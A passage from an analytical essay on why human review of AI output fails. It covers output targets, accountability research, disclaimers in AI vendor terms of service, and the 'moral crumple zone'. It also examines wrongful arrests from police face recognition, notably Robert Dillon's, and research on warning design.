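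A target that affects promotions and dismissals creates an incentive similar to a bonus for each case, which few reviewers receive. An employer who cannot measure checking can still encourage it by rewarding output less, because the reviewer then loses less by stopping to check. An employer with enough staff can also separate the duties. In the model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to someone else. In the benefits office, one worker could close cases against a target while another checked the drafts on a fixed salary, with no target. Human review under an output target combines the two duties in one job, which, according to the theory, is the arrangement employers have most reason to avoid. How much this reduces checking in practice depends on how far reviewers care about accuracy for its own sake, which the theory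 doesn't cover.

### Making people answer for accuracy

An employer can also try to increase the loss the reviewer bears if an error gets through, which is *L* in the inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. Psychologists have mostly studied this as accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else. Sluga's dissertation on the subject, *Hour of Judgment*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's observation that laboratory studies tend to create a "social vacuum", in which people need not consider how others will react to their decisions. The students who obeyed most of the wrong instructions in the flight simulator were in a similar position. According to Skitka, each worked alone in a cubicle while the experimenter withdrew to a separate station.

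Accountability did reduce errors in other experiments by the same researchers. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues studied two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

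*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested the idea on 52 undergraduates, who did a simulated combat identification task with an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. The experiment was small, with about thirteen people in each combination of aid and accountability if the groups were equal. An aid that is wrong two times in five also gives attentive users frequent practice in catching its errors, and they would not get that practice with a system that rarely errs.

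Skitka and Mosier's group had professional pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots were told they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. When the researchers later analysed what the pilots said about themselves, they found that those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

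Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter holding them accountable may have added little to the accountability they felt. Conscientiousness may also lead pilots both to check more and to feel more accountable, in which case a manager could not make people check more by telling them they are accountable. A comparison made after the fact cannot show whether feeling accountable causes the checking. Either way, the result is discouraging for disclaimers, because telling users that they are responsible for verifying the output is a weak form of externally imposed accountability.

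The pilots were also likely to remember cues that had not been there. When they explained a decision, they filled in the evidence they would have expected to see. A reviewer who signs a statement that they have checked a file may therefore sincerely believe it even though it is false.

A theoretical model by a team led from the University of Bath, published online by the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, also gives accountability a central place, though it concerns managers' own use of AI. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the model's two paths. In the first, a manager under time pressure asks the AI for a quick recommendation and moves on. If this becomes a habit, the manager may stop gathering first-hand information and asking colleagues for different views, and gradually lose the ability to judge a situation independently,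 which the researchers call "epistemic de-skilling". In the second, a manager who must justify the decision to colleagues, customers or a regulator has more reason to question the AI's answer, and may come to reason better.

The model has no supporting data yet. Nordqvist cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but the survey relied on the workers' own accounts and could not show what caused the difference. If the model is right, managers as well as staff may stop discussing the work. A supervisor who no longer asks staff what they think is also less likely to hear that this month's drafts have been using the wrong year's income.

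### When staff know what the manager wants

Whether accountability makes people more accurate depends on who asks for the justification. In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock asked people for their thoughts on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose politics they did not know. Those who knew the listener's politics took the short cut of moving their stated views towards the listener's. Those who did not know thought about the issues in more complex ways.

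When a manager openly wants speed, the easiest way for a reviewer to be ready for the manager's questions is to have closed the file. Reminding staff that they are accountable for their work could then make them faster instead of more careful. When leaders tell staff to move fast, as the Pentagon's have about AI, everyone below them knows which answer will please. Reviewers would have more reason to look at the evidence if an outside auditor picked files unpredictably and they could not guess the auditor's opinion of each one.

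This applies Tetlock's result to a quite different setting. His participants were discussing political questions with no agreed answer, so they lost nothing by agreeing with the listener. A reviewer who rushes to please a manager may wrongly refuse an applicant, who may then appeal, and the same manager may later ask why the refusal went out. Most managers also say they want accuracy, so staff have to work out which wish is stronger, and they will probably judge by what the manager asks about every week. None of the accountability experiments gave participants a boss who visibly preferred speed, so the claim that such a boss increases automation bias is a reasonable inference that these experiments did not test.

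Some evidence shows how managers behave when they are themselves under pressure to approve of AI. Enriquez (2026), in *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, draws on interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months. Fearing for their jobs, they complained less and often went along with requests to introduce AI where it had little value. Senior leaders could track how actively each team used the tools. Managers would credit an error-free draft to an AI tool that had failed to produce a single coherent version.

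The managers who did this had noticed that the output was bad, thrown it away and written the draft themselves, so in one sense their review worked. But the pressure kept them from reporting the failure. Executives who see only the good drafts will overestimate the tool and may set targets to match, and colleagues who hear only success stories will underestimate *p*, the chance that the next output is wrong. Enriquez does not say how many of the 50 described each experience, so the interviews show that such concealment happens but not how common it is.

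Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an opinion article, that time shortages, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it socially rational to rely on automation. The experiments by Spatola that the article summarises concern a narrower point. People whose AI gave them direct answers, instead of helping them to think a problem through, relied on it more over time. When it later gave incorrect guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola also found that human experts influence people's decisions more than algorithms do. If that holds in offices, reviewers will find it harder to reject a draft that a supervisor has already praised than the same draft from the system alone.

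### Whether a second person helps

The second part of the claim about managers is that staff catch fewer errors when they have less opportunity to discuss the output. Skitka's group used the flight simulator to test whether two people notice more than one. They had 48 students fly alone and another 96 fly in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the map and gauges. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, in place of navigation and radio work. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring. As before, there were six chances to make each kind of error.

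Participants missed an average of 1.85 events and obeyed an average of 3.25 wrong instructions, and pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), reports that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error. A parallel study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

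The result is more surprising than it may look. Someone who misses 1.85 events out of six has about a 31 per cent chance of missing each one. If two such people watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), or roughly 0.6 events out of six. A drop from 1.85 to 0.6 should have been detectable in an experiment of this size, although a drop of half an event could easily have gone undetected.

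One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. If sharing the job raises each person's chance of missing an event from 31 to 56 per cent, two people together will miss 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 31 per cent of events, the same share as one person working alone.

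The two may also make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a given error is

*m*² + *ρ* · *m* · (1 − *m*).

With *m* at 0.3, both reviewers miss 9 per cent of errors if their misses are unrelated (*ρ* = 0), 19.5 per cent if *ρ* is 0.5, and 30 per cent if they always miss the same errors. A colleague who reads the AI's draft, sees that the first reviewer has approved it and glances at the file is likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistake. This is much less likely if the colleague works out the applicant's income from the documents before seeing the draft or the first reviewer's decision. The X-ray experiment by Rieger and Manzey also supports inspecting the evidence before seeing the advice.

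A second opinion is therefore most useful when the person giving it has evidence and judges it independently. The opinion also has to be able to change the outcome. In the simulator, only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot in time. In an office, two reviewers who disagree need a few minutes to find out who is right, and a manager who wants little discussion is unlikely to have allowed that time.

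In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives, an employer does best to make each task the responsibility of just one person. Two people who are both responsible for checking a file can each leave it to the other. A deployer that wants a second reviewer could give that person a separate task, such as recalculating the income, and record who did it.

Neither the crew experiment nor the theory shows that discussion is useless. Pairs could confer, but the researchers did not compare pairs who talked with pairs who kept silent. Colleagues in an office may also have more to tell each other than two strangers watching gauges. A worker who discovers on Monday that the system has confused two tax years can warn five others by lunch, so they know which drafts to distrust. The disclaimer does not identify those drafts. This seems a better reason to protect discussion than the hope that a second reviewer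 will catch what the first missed, but it is based on reasoning about how offices work, without experimental evidence.

### The "AI employee"

Social loafing may extend to machines that an employer presents as colleagues. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, asked more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals to assess the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers told one group that a human employee had produced it, another that an AI tool had, and the rest that a named AI "employee" had.

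People in the last group found fewer of the errors. They felt less accountable, tended to blame the AI rather than themselves for a mistake, and were more likely to ask another employee to review the work. Everyone had the same document, so the label probably caused the difference. Rogelberg doesn't report how large the difference was, and it may be too small to matter much in practice.

Asking a colleague for another review would be cautious if the colleague started afresh from the evidence, but Matthew Kropp, who led the study, regards it as shifting responsibility to someone else. As the student pilots suggest, the person who passes the document on could read it less carefully because a colleague will also look at it, and the colleague could assume that the first reader has already read it carefully.

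Managers choose how to label AI. Nearly a third of those surveyed in the United States, Canada and the European Union described it as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth put AI agents on the company's organisation chart. According to Kropp, they hoped that this would make staff more willing to accept the technology. In the experiment, the label did not make people more willing to adopt AI, but they worried more about being replaced by it and checked less well.

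### The effort of disagreeing

A reviewer who has looked at the evidence and found an error still has to act on it, and many systems make this harder than letting the error through. Suppose that a reviewer has studied a file and thinks the draft is wrong with probability *w*. A wrong final decision costs the reviewer *L*, whether they wrongly approved the draft or wrongly rejected it, and rejecting takes *k* minutes longer because the reviewer has to write down reasons. Rejecting is worthwhile for the reviewer only if *w* · *L* is greater than (1 − *w*) · *L* + *k*, which means that

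*w* > ½ + *k* / (2*L*).

If explaining a rejection takes 12 minutes and a wrong decision is as bad for the reviewer as losing an hour, they will reject any draft that they think is more than 60 per cent likely to be wrong. If a wrong decision is only as bad as losing 20 minutes, because supervisors rarely trace errors, they need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the draft is wrong. If it is less bad than losing 12 minutes, they will approve the draft even when they are certain that it is wrong. A reviewer who knows in advance that they will approve the draft has no reason to open the file.

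The requirement does the most harm where reviewers suffer few of the consequences of errors, and an output target increases the harm by making the 12 minutes more valuable. Making rejection harder discourages justified and unjustified rejections alike, as the extra typing did in Beck's emissions experiment. It can still be sensible when a system is very reliable and its reviewers are not.

Some employers even penalise workers for overriding the system. In earlier research on delivery work, Enriquez recorded the case of an Amazon driver whose prescribed route in 2019 had no way in or out. The driver could leave the route to deliver the package and get an automatic citation, or follow the route and never deliver it. Over the following week, other drivers added nearly a hundred similar examples to the discussion.

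The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, provides an official example of unequal effort. Its tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends next steps for officials to consider in a person's case. A notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office's explanation that the tool applies "business rules", which include or exclude records according to set conditions, and saves staff from searching for their next case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and the scheme for settled EU citizens.

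Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents on IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. According to the group, they show that the tool does work in the unequal way described above. Officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They can also change a rejected recommendation for longer than an accepted one, so they have more time to switch to the tool's recommendation than to switch away from it. The group asked what would stop officials with "punishing targets" and a backlog from simply approving whatever the tool recommends. In August 2025 it made a formal complaint to the regulator. Its summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), argues that these features discourage fair scrutiny.

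The documents are good evidence of how the Home Office designed the procedure, but they do not show how often officials accept wrong recommendations, or whether they would accept fewer if accepting and rejecting took the same effort. The ministry may also have a legitimate reason for wanting explanations of rejections, since these can show where the rules are going wrong. It could ask for a short reason for acceptances as well, but even at one minute per case, a reviewer with 120 cases a day would spend two hours writing. Under a fixed target, that would leave two hours less for checking.

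## What AI contracts tell users to do, and what police did with such warnings

The line "AI can make mistakes" at the foot of a benefits worker's screen often comes from a contract. AI vendors typically warn in their terms of service that output may be wrong, make the customer responsible for checking it, and limit what they will pay if an error causes harm. Most vendors have separate terms for individuals and organisations. At work, front-line users are subject to terms accepted by someone else, who may never see a draft decision.

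### Terms for individuals

Anyone who opens a personal ChatGPT account outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area agrees to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Users must check output for accuracy before they use or share it, with human review "as appropriate", and should not rely on it as their only source of facts. OpenAI also forbids them to use output about a person in ways that could affect that person legally or materially, such as decisions about credit, employment, housing or insurance. Read literally, this forbids a benefits worker to paste an applicant's file into a personal account and use the answer in the decision, even if the worker checks every figure.

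Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell individuals who use its Claude models not to rely on output, or on actions that Claude takes for them, without independently confirming that either is right. The terms also warn that output may be materially inaccurate even when its detail makes it look accurate. This is more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because it tells readers not to treat detail as a sign of reliability.

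Google's terms for its research tool NotebookLM similarly say that users should carefully evaluate all output before relying on it, and should not rely on it at all for medical or legal matters, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Elon Musk's company xAI warns that output may contain "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, and may be unsuitable for the user's purpose. Jacobs quotes the xAI warning in *Microsoft's AI in its own terms* to show that Microsoft is not the only company whose terms cast doubt on its own product.

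Microsoft's wording attracted the most attention. Microsoft (2025) stated in its terms for the consumer version of Copilot, its AI assistant, that the product was "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. The same terms ask users to check Copilot's information before they make decisions or act, which suggests that Microsoft expected some people to use it for more than entertainment.

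When the line became widely known in spring 2026, commentators contrasted it with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as a work tool. Microsoft replied that Copilot was for all kinds of use, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). The company also accepted that the terms needed updating, as ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reported, but it had not yet replaced the line.

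Some of the ridicule was misplaced. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* points out that the phrase did not apply to business customers. The terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software, unless a particular app states otherwise. But the two products have nearly the same name, so an employee could easily confuse them and would have to read the terms to find out which warning applied.

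### Terms for organisations

Under OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy. The customer is also responsible for everything its staff do under its account. The agreement omits the words "including by utilizing human review as appropriate", which ended the clause on evaluating output in an older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*.

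Human review is instead required by OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which prohibit all customers from automating high-stakes actions without it in areas such as insurance, employment, migration and essential government services. Since 20 November 2026, police forces and other law enforcement users have also needed OpenAI's approval. A benefits office with a business account may therefore let the AI draft decisions about applicants if a person reviews them, but an individual with a personal account may not.

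OpenAI does not specify how thorough this review must be or how long it should take. An office that allowed two minutes per file could claim to comply, even though the reviewer in the worked example could not fully check any case in that time.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are more specific for some products. Clinicians should always verify the output of ChatGPT for Healthcare and should not rely on it primarily or solely in decisions about a patient. People who use "dots", OpenAI's agents that can send messages and make purchases, must set limits on them and review what they do. These agents appeal to users because they save time, but following the terms takes up some of the time saved.

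Anthropic is unusual in requiring business customers to pass the warning on. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which a newer version has since replaced, a customer "must notify its Users" not to rely on factual statements in the output without independently checking them. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause, and its terms for sales to American government bodies through a reseller also require customers to notify users.

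Anthropic's *Usage Policy* adds requirements for uses with a higher risk of harming individuals. When Claude helps with legal, financial or employment matters, these include human oversight and telling people that AI is involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explains that the requirements apply only where the output faces consumers, not to dealings between businesses. They would clearly cover an AI tool that answers applicants directly. It is less clear whether they would cover a draft that only an official sees, even though an error in it could harm the applicant just as much.

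### Who pays for an error

The terms differ more in their instructions to users than in how they divide the cost of a mistake.

| Terms | Who must evaluate the output | Usual limit on what the vendor pays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | The user | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, organisations | The customer | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, individuals | The user | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
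| Anthropic, organisations (2024 version) | The customer, which must also warn its users | 12 months' fees |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | The user | No figure in the Copilot terms |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone with a free account could recover at most $100 from either. The limits apply only as far as the law allows, and OpenAI's limit for organisations does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same limit and exclusions in the version dated January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* shows that a version from June 2025 was still in place in October 2026.

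An applicant who loses a month's rent because of a wrong refusal has not agreed to these terms, so the limits do not restrict the applicant's claim. The applicant would still have to show that somebody was legally at fault. If the applicant sued OpenAI, the benefits office might have to cover OpenAI's costs, because business customers promise to do so for claims related to their content. The older business terms define that content to include the AI's output.

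Vendors do agree to pay for one kind of claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both defend business customers against claims that the service infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. The contracts assign each cost to the side that is better placed to prevent the problem. A vendor chooses its training data and can reduce the risk of infringement, while a customer decides what to use the output for and who checks it.

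### The two jobs of a disclaimer

A disclaimer can inform the person who uses an AI's output, and it can settle who pays when the output is wrong. It informs users only if they see it while they are working and can act on what it says. It can settle who pays even if no user ever reads it, because it only needs the agreement of someone with authority to sign, perhaps years before the error.

Anthropic's consumer terms use capital letters in the section on warranties and the limits on what the company will pay, which Anthropic says is "to make sure that you see it". The advice to confirm output independently is in ordinary type. American companies commonly put such limits in capitals for legal reasons, so this is not evidence that Anthropic cares less about accuracy.

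The second job could still lead to more checking, because it makes errors more expensive for the deployer, which decides how much time its reviewers get. In the worked example, one reviewer handling 120 cases a day misses about one more error a day than two reviewers who share them. Suppose the second reviewer costs $200 a day. An office that considered only its own finances would hire one if each missed error cost it more than $200 on average. If only one wrong decision in ten led to a successful appeal or claim, each successful appeal or claim would have to cost the office more than $2,000 to justify the hire.

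Whether this works therefore depends on how often the victims of errors discover them and can act on them. A company that uses AI to check its invoices, for example, can lose its own money through errors, so it has good reason to allow enough time for checking. A benefits office has much less reason to do so if its applicants seldom appeal, even if its contract makes it responsible for every decision.

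The contract increases the organisation's loss from an error. In the inequality *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, *L* is the reviewer's own loss, which increases only if the organisation passes some of its loss on, for instance by disciplining the person who approved the draft. Doing so gives the reviewer a reason to be careful but doesn't give them more time to check the draft.

### From the signature to the screen

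In the benefits office, a contract clause about checking output can fail to reach the worker. An executive with authority to bind the office accepts the vendor's agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, clicking "I agree" or simply using the service counts as acceptance. The agreement makes the office solely responsible for evaluating the output but does not specify who in the office should do it.

The office's technical staff then connect the model to the case system and decide whether a warning appears, how large it is and whether it stays on the screen. If the office buys the whole system from another company that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, there are two contracts between the model and the worker, and the office may never have read the one between its supplier and the model's developer. Anthropic's clause on notifying users reduces this problem, but a sentence in a training course that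 staff took a year ago might satisfy the clause.

The supervisor who sets the output target is usually not a party to these contracts, but the employer is. The employer could tell supervisors to allow time for the evaluation it has promised to carry out. However, none of the terms described here limits how many cases a reviewer may handle, so a supervisor can double the target without anyone having to check the contract.

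### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described how people with limited control over an automated system often absorb the blame when the whole system fails. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

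The benefits worker with two minutes per file is a nearly pure example of this. If the wrong refusal becomes public, the vendor can point to its contract, the office can point to the line on the screen, and both can correctly say that the worker approved the draft. None of this would show who decided that two minutes was enough. Jacobs mentions that Amazon responded similarly, attributing two outages to user error after engineers had let an AI coding tool make changes without enough supervision.

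Blaming the nearest person is sometimes fair, since some reviewers have plenty of time and good evidence and still don't look. Elish's argument applies to the extent that the person lacked control. An inquiry can assess this control by asking how long the reviewer had, what evidence was available and what happened to colleagues who missed their targets.

When accused of pushing responsibility onto others, vendors can reasonably reply that they cannot see or control how a customer works. One office may use a model to draft benefits decisions while another uses the same model to write birthday greetings. OpenAI's business agreement lets it use customers' content only for limited purposes, such as providing the service and preventing abuse, and most customers would object if OpenAI watched their staff at work. If a vendor had to pay for every error, it would also have to charge careful customers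 higher prices to cover errors made by others.

The reply is weaker for high-stakes uses, because vendors already ask more questions about them. Before making an exception to its usage policies, OpenAI considers the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply. It could also ask how many cases each reviewer handles.

OpenAI promises to cover copyright claims, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A vendor could similarly offer to share the cost of factual errors with customers who can show that their reviewers had enough time to check. It would probably hesitate, because the harm from wrong decisions is hard to estimate in advance. Limited cover for a few well-understood tasks seems more realistic.

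### Warnings in police face recognition

Police use of face recognition shows what can happen to such warnings. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and software compares the face with stored photographs and lists the most similar faces, each with a score. Police forces and suppliers generally describe the results as leads that officers must investigate.

The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supports, explains that a facial recognition score of 93 per cent measures how similar two templates are, not the chance that they show the same person. The software lists the closest faces in its database, so if the culprit's photograph is not there, every name on the list is wrong.

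Searching a large database also produces more false matches. FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If each photograph of an innocent person had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a certain score, about 38 of them would reach it. Even if the culprit's photograph also reached that score, a face picked at random from those that did would be the right one only about one time in forty.

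One Louisiana agency had agreed by contract that officers "must conduct further research" after a search. A false match nevertheless led to a Louisiana warrant for Randal Reid, and police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022. According to the ACLU, Reid had never been to Louisiana. The clause was an instruction, which is stronger than a warning that results may be wrong, but it left officers to judge how much research was enough. A breach might have given the supplier grounds for complaint, but the clause did not prevent the arrest.

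### The arrest of Robert Dillon

The Florida lawsuit gives much more detail, though this account comes mainly from Robert Dillon's lawyers. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer later photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen, with the man's face turned partly away and in shadow. The lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office put these photographs through face recognition. In December the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was a "93% match on facial features".

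The investigating officer called Dillon the same day. Dillon denied involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had not witnessed the whole encounter but knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked out Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure.

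The investigating officer also requested data from number-plate cameras, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer applied for a warrant, citing the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice. The officer did not mention in the application the number-plate search, Dillon's denial, or the fact that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from Dillon's home. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and borrowed money for his bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

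The manager's identification added little to the match, although it looked like independent support. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the police then chose the other five photographs to resemble Dillon. Even an innocent man selected this way is likely to look more like the culprit than the men in the other photographs do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 80 per cent of the time when his photograph is included, and picks an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time if the police found him in some other way. A detective who thought the suspect 50 per cent likely to be guilty should raise that to about 94 per cent when the witness picks him. If witnesses would pick an innocent suspect half the time because he looks like the culprit, the figure should rise only to about 62 per cent. According to the ACLU, witnesses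 wrongly picked out the suspect in this way in more than half of the known wrongful arrests.

Comparing the faces more carefully might not have helped much either. According to the complaint, professional examiners are wrong about 30 per cent of the time on average in simulated tasks. Checks that did not depend on Dillon's appearance would have been more useful. The suspect had probably ordered by phone or online, and older footage might have shown one of his earlier visits more clearly. The lawyers believe the police requested neither the order records nor the older footage.

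### Where the warning was lost

The Pinellas sheriff's training materials describe FACES as an investigative tool only, and the Jacksonville Beach police had a written order stating that its results were "strictly investigative leads". But the order did not explain how to follow up a lead, what evidence a warrant application needed or who should review it. The lawyers also believe that the sergeant's email contained no caveat.

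The score, however, went from the email into the officer's notes and then into the warrant application. A number is easy to copy and supports the officer's request, which a caveat would weaken. The judge deciding whether there was enough evidence therefore saw the score without the force's own rule about how to treat it. A form that asked for independent evidence and printed the rule beside the score would at least have kept the two together.

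An earlier Jacksonville case suggests that a low score may not protect people either. In 2015, detectives investigating a fifty-dollar drug sale ran a poor photograph through FACES. The software gave the match a low confidence score, yet an analyst told officers that Willie Allen Lynch was probably the seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but did not get the records he needed to challenge the system properly.

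The Pinellas sheriff's office denied any responsibility for Dillon's arrest in its response to the lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It argued that results are never "matches" and that independent investigation is always necessary. It also pointed to an agreement that required the Jacksonville Beach police to send officers for training before they used the system. It said the case reflected "a people problem" and that liability lay solely with any officer who treated the result as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

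Much of this is fair. The investigating officer had months to look into the case and had already received evidence that pointed away from Dillon, so he was not the powerless operator Elish had in mind. But several other people contributed, including the sergeant who reported a "match" and whoever wrote a policy without any steps to follow. The training agreement also had a gap, because it covered officers who used the system, and the investigating officer only received the result from another agency.

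Automation bias may not explain the arrest. If the officer believed the score despite the contrary evidence, he made a typical commission error. But the complaint accuses him of deliberately leaving that evidence out, and a warning about accuracy would do little to prevent that. Detectives also fixated on the wrong suspect long before they had AI, for example after a tip from an informant.

The case is even weaker evidence about pressure for speed, because the investigation lay untouched for six months and nobody needed to rush it. A heavy caseload could have caused both the delay and the lack of checking, but that is speculation.

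As far as the record shows, the lawsuit is still at an early stage. The amended complaint, filed on 13 July 2026, names the city of Jacksonville Beach, the investigating officer, the Jacksonville sergeant and the Jacksonville sheriff as defendants. Biometric Update also lists the Pinellas sheriff's office as a defendant, but the amended complaint does not. Dillon's lawyers are asking the court to declare that the police acted unlawfully and to order a change in police practice.

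### What the known cases can establish

The complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face recognition results. Detroit police held Robert Williams for about thirty hours in 2020. Jalil Richardson of North Carolina spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false result in a car theft case. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

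The true number is probably higher. Kimberlee Williams's June 2021 arrest became public only in April 2026, and Christopher Gatlin's August 2021 arrest only in January 2025, so more arrests from recent years may still become public. People who plead guilty to a lesser charge, or never learn that police used face recognition, may not appear in any count.

Nobody knows how many searches the police have made, so the number of wrongful arrests cannot give a failure rate. If police had made 10,000 searches, fifteen wrongful arrests would be about one in 670. If they had made a million, it would be about one in 67,000. Even with a reliable total, researchers could not tell how well warnings work without knowing how often the software suggested an innocent person and how often officers investigated properly and ruled that person out. Cases in which officers did so rarely reach a newspaper or a court.

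The known arrests show that a written warning, and even a contractual duty to investigate, can fail to prevent serious harm, but not how often this happens or whether officers with no warning would have done worse. The causes are also uncertain. In the Dillon complaint, the lawyers blame automation bias, photo line-ups built around a false match, and a lack of training and supervision, but these are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. Detroit and Indiana no longer rely on officers' judgment at this point and forbid arrests based only on a face recognition result and a photo line-up, the combination of evidence that police used against Dillon.

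## Whether warnings change how people use AI output

The police cases show that officers can fail to follow a written warning, but not why. An officer may never have seen the warning, may not have believed it, or may have believed it but lacked the time or the will to act. Researchers who study warnings on medicines, machinery and chemicals treat these failures separately because each needs a different remedy.

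### The steps between a warning and an action

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning travels from a source, through a channel such as a label or a screen, to the person at risk. That person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to follow it before their behaviour changes. A failure at any stage can stop the process (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001, *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*).

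Under the model, a disclaimer changes what a reviewer of AI output does only if they notice it, read it, understand it, believe it and are able to act on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the reviewers who reach each step get past it. The disclaimer then changes what about 33 per cent of all reviewers do (0.8⁵). If only 20 per cent of those who reach the last step have time to act, the figure falls to about 8 per cent. Making the disclaimer so large that everybody notices it would then raise the figure only to about 10 per cent.

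According to Wogalter and colleagues, an effective warning has a signal word such as "danger", a description of the hazard, an explanation of the consequences and an instruction for avoiding them. "AI can make mistakes" describes the hazard only in general terms and leaves out the rest. A benefits worker who reads it doesn't learn that the system sometimes uses income from the wrong year, or that the right figure is on the payslip.

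A permanent disclaimer is more likely to fail because people stop noticing it, or because those who do read it don't know what to look for, than because people don't believe it. The students in the flight simulator already knew that their aid was fallible.

An output target can stop reviewers from acting on a disclaimer they have read and believed. If a check takes twelve minutes and reviewers have four minutes for each case, they cannot complete the check for most cases.

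Experience also affects how people respond to warnings. Wogalter and colleagues cite a study in which people who had been injured by a consumer product, or knew someone who had been, reported a stronger intention to take precautions. Reviewers of AI output who never hear about the errors they approved have no comparable experience.

### How people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) by asking students to download and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students used an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do.

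The researchers had told the students not to install any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these rules and knew that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. About a third of the notices they saw listed one of the forbidden permissions.

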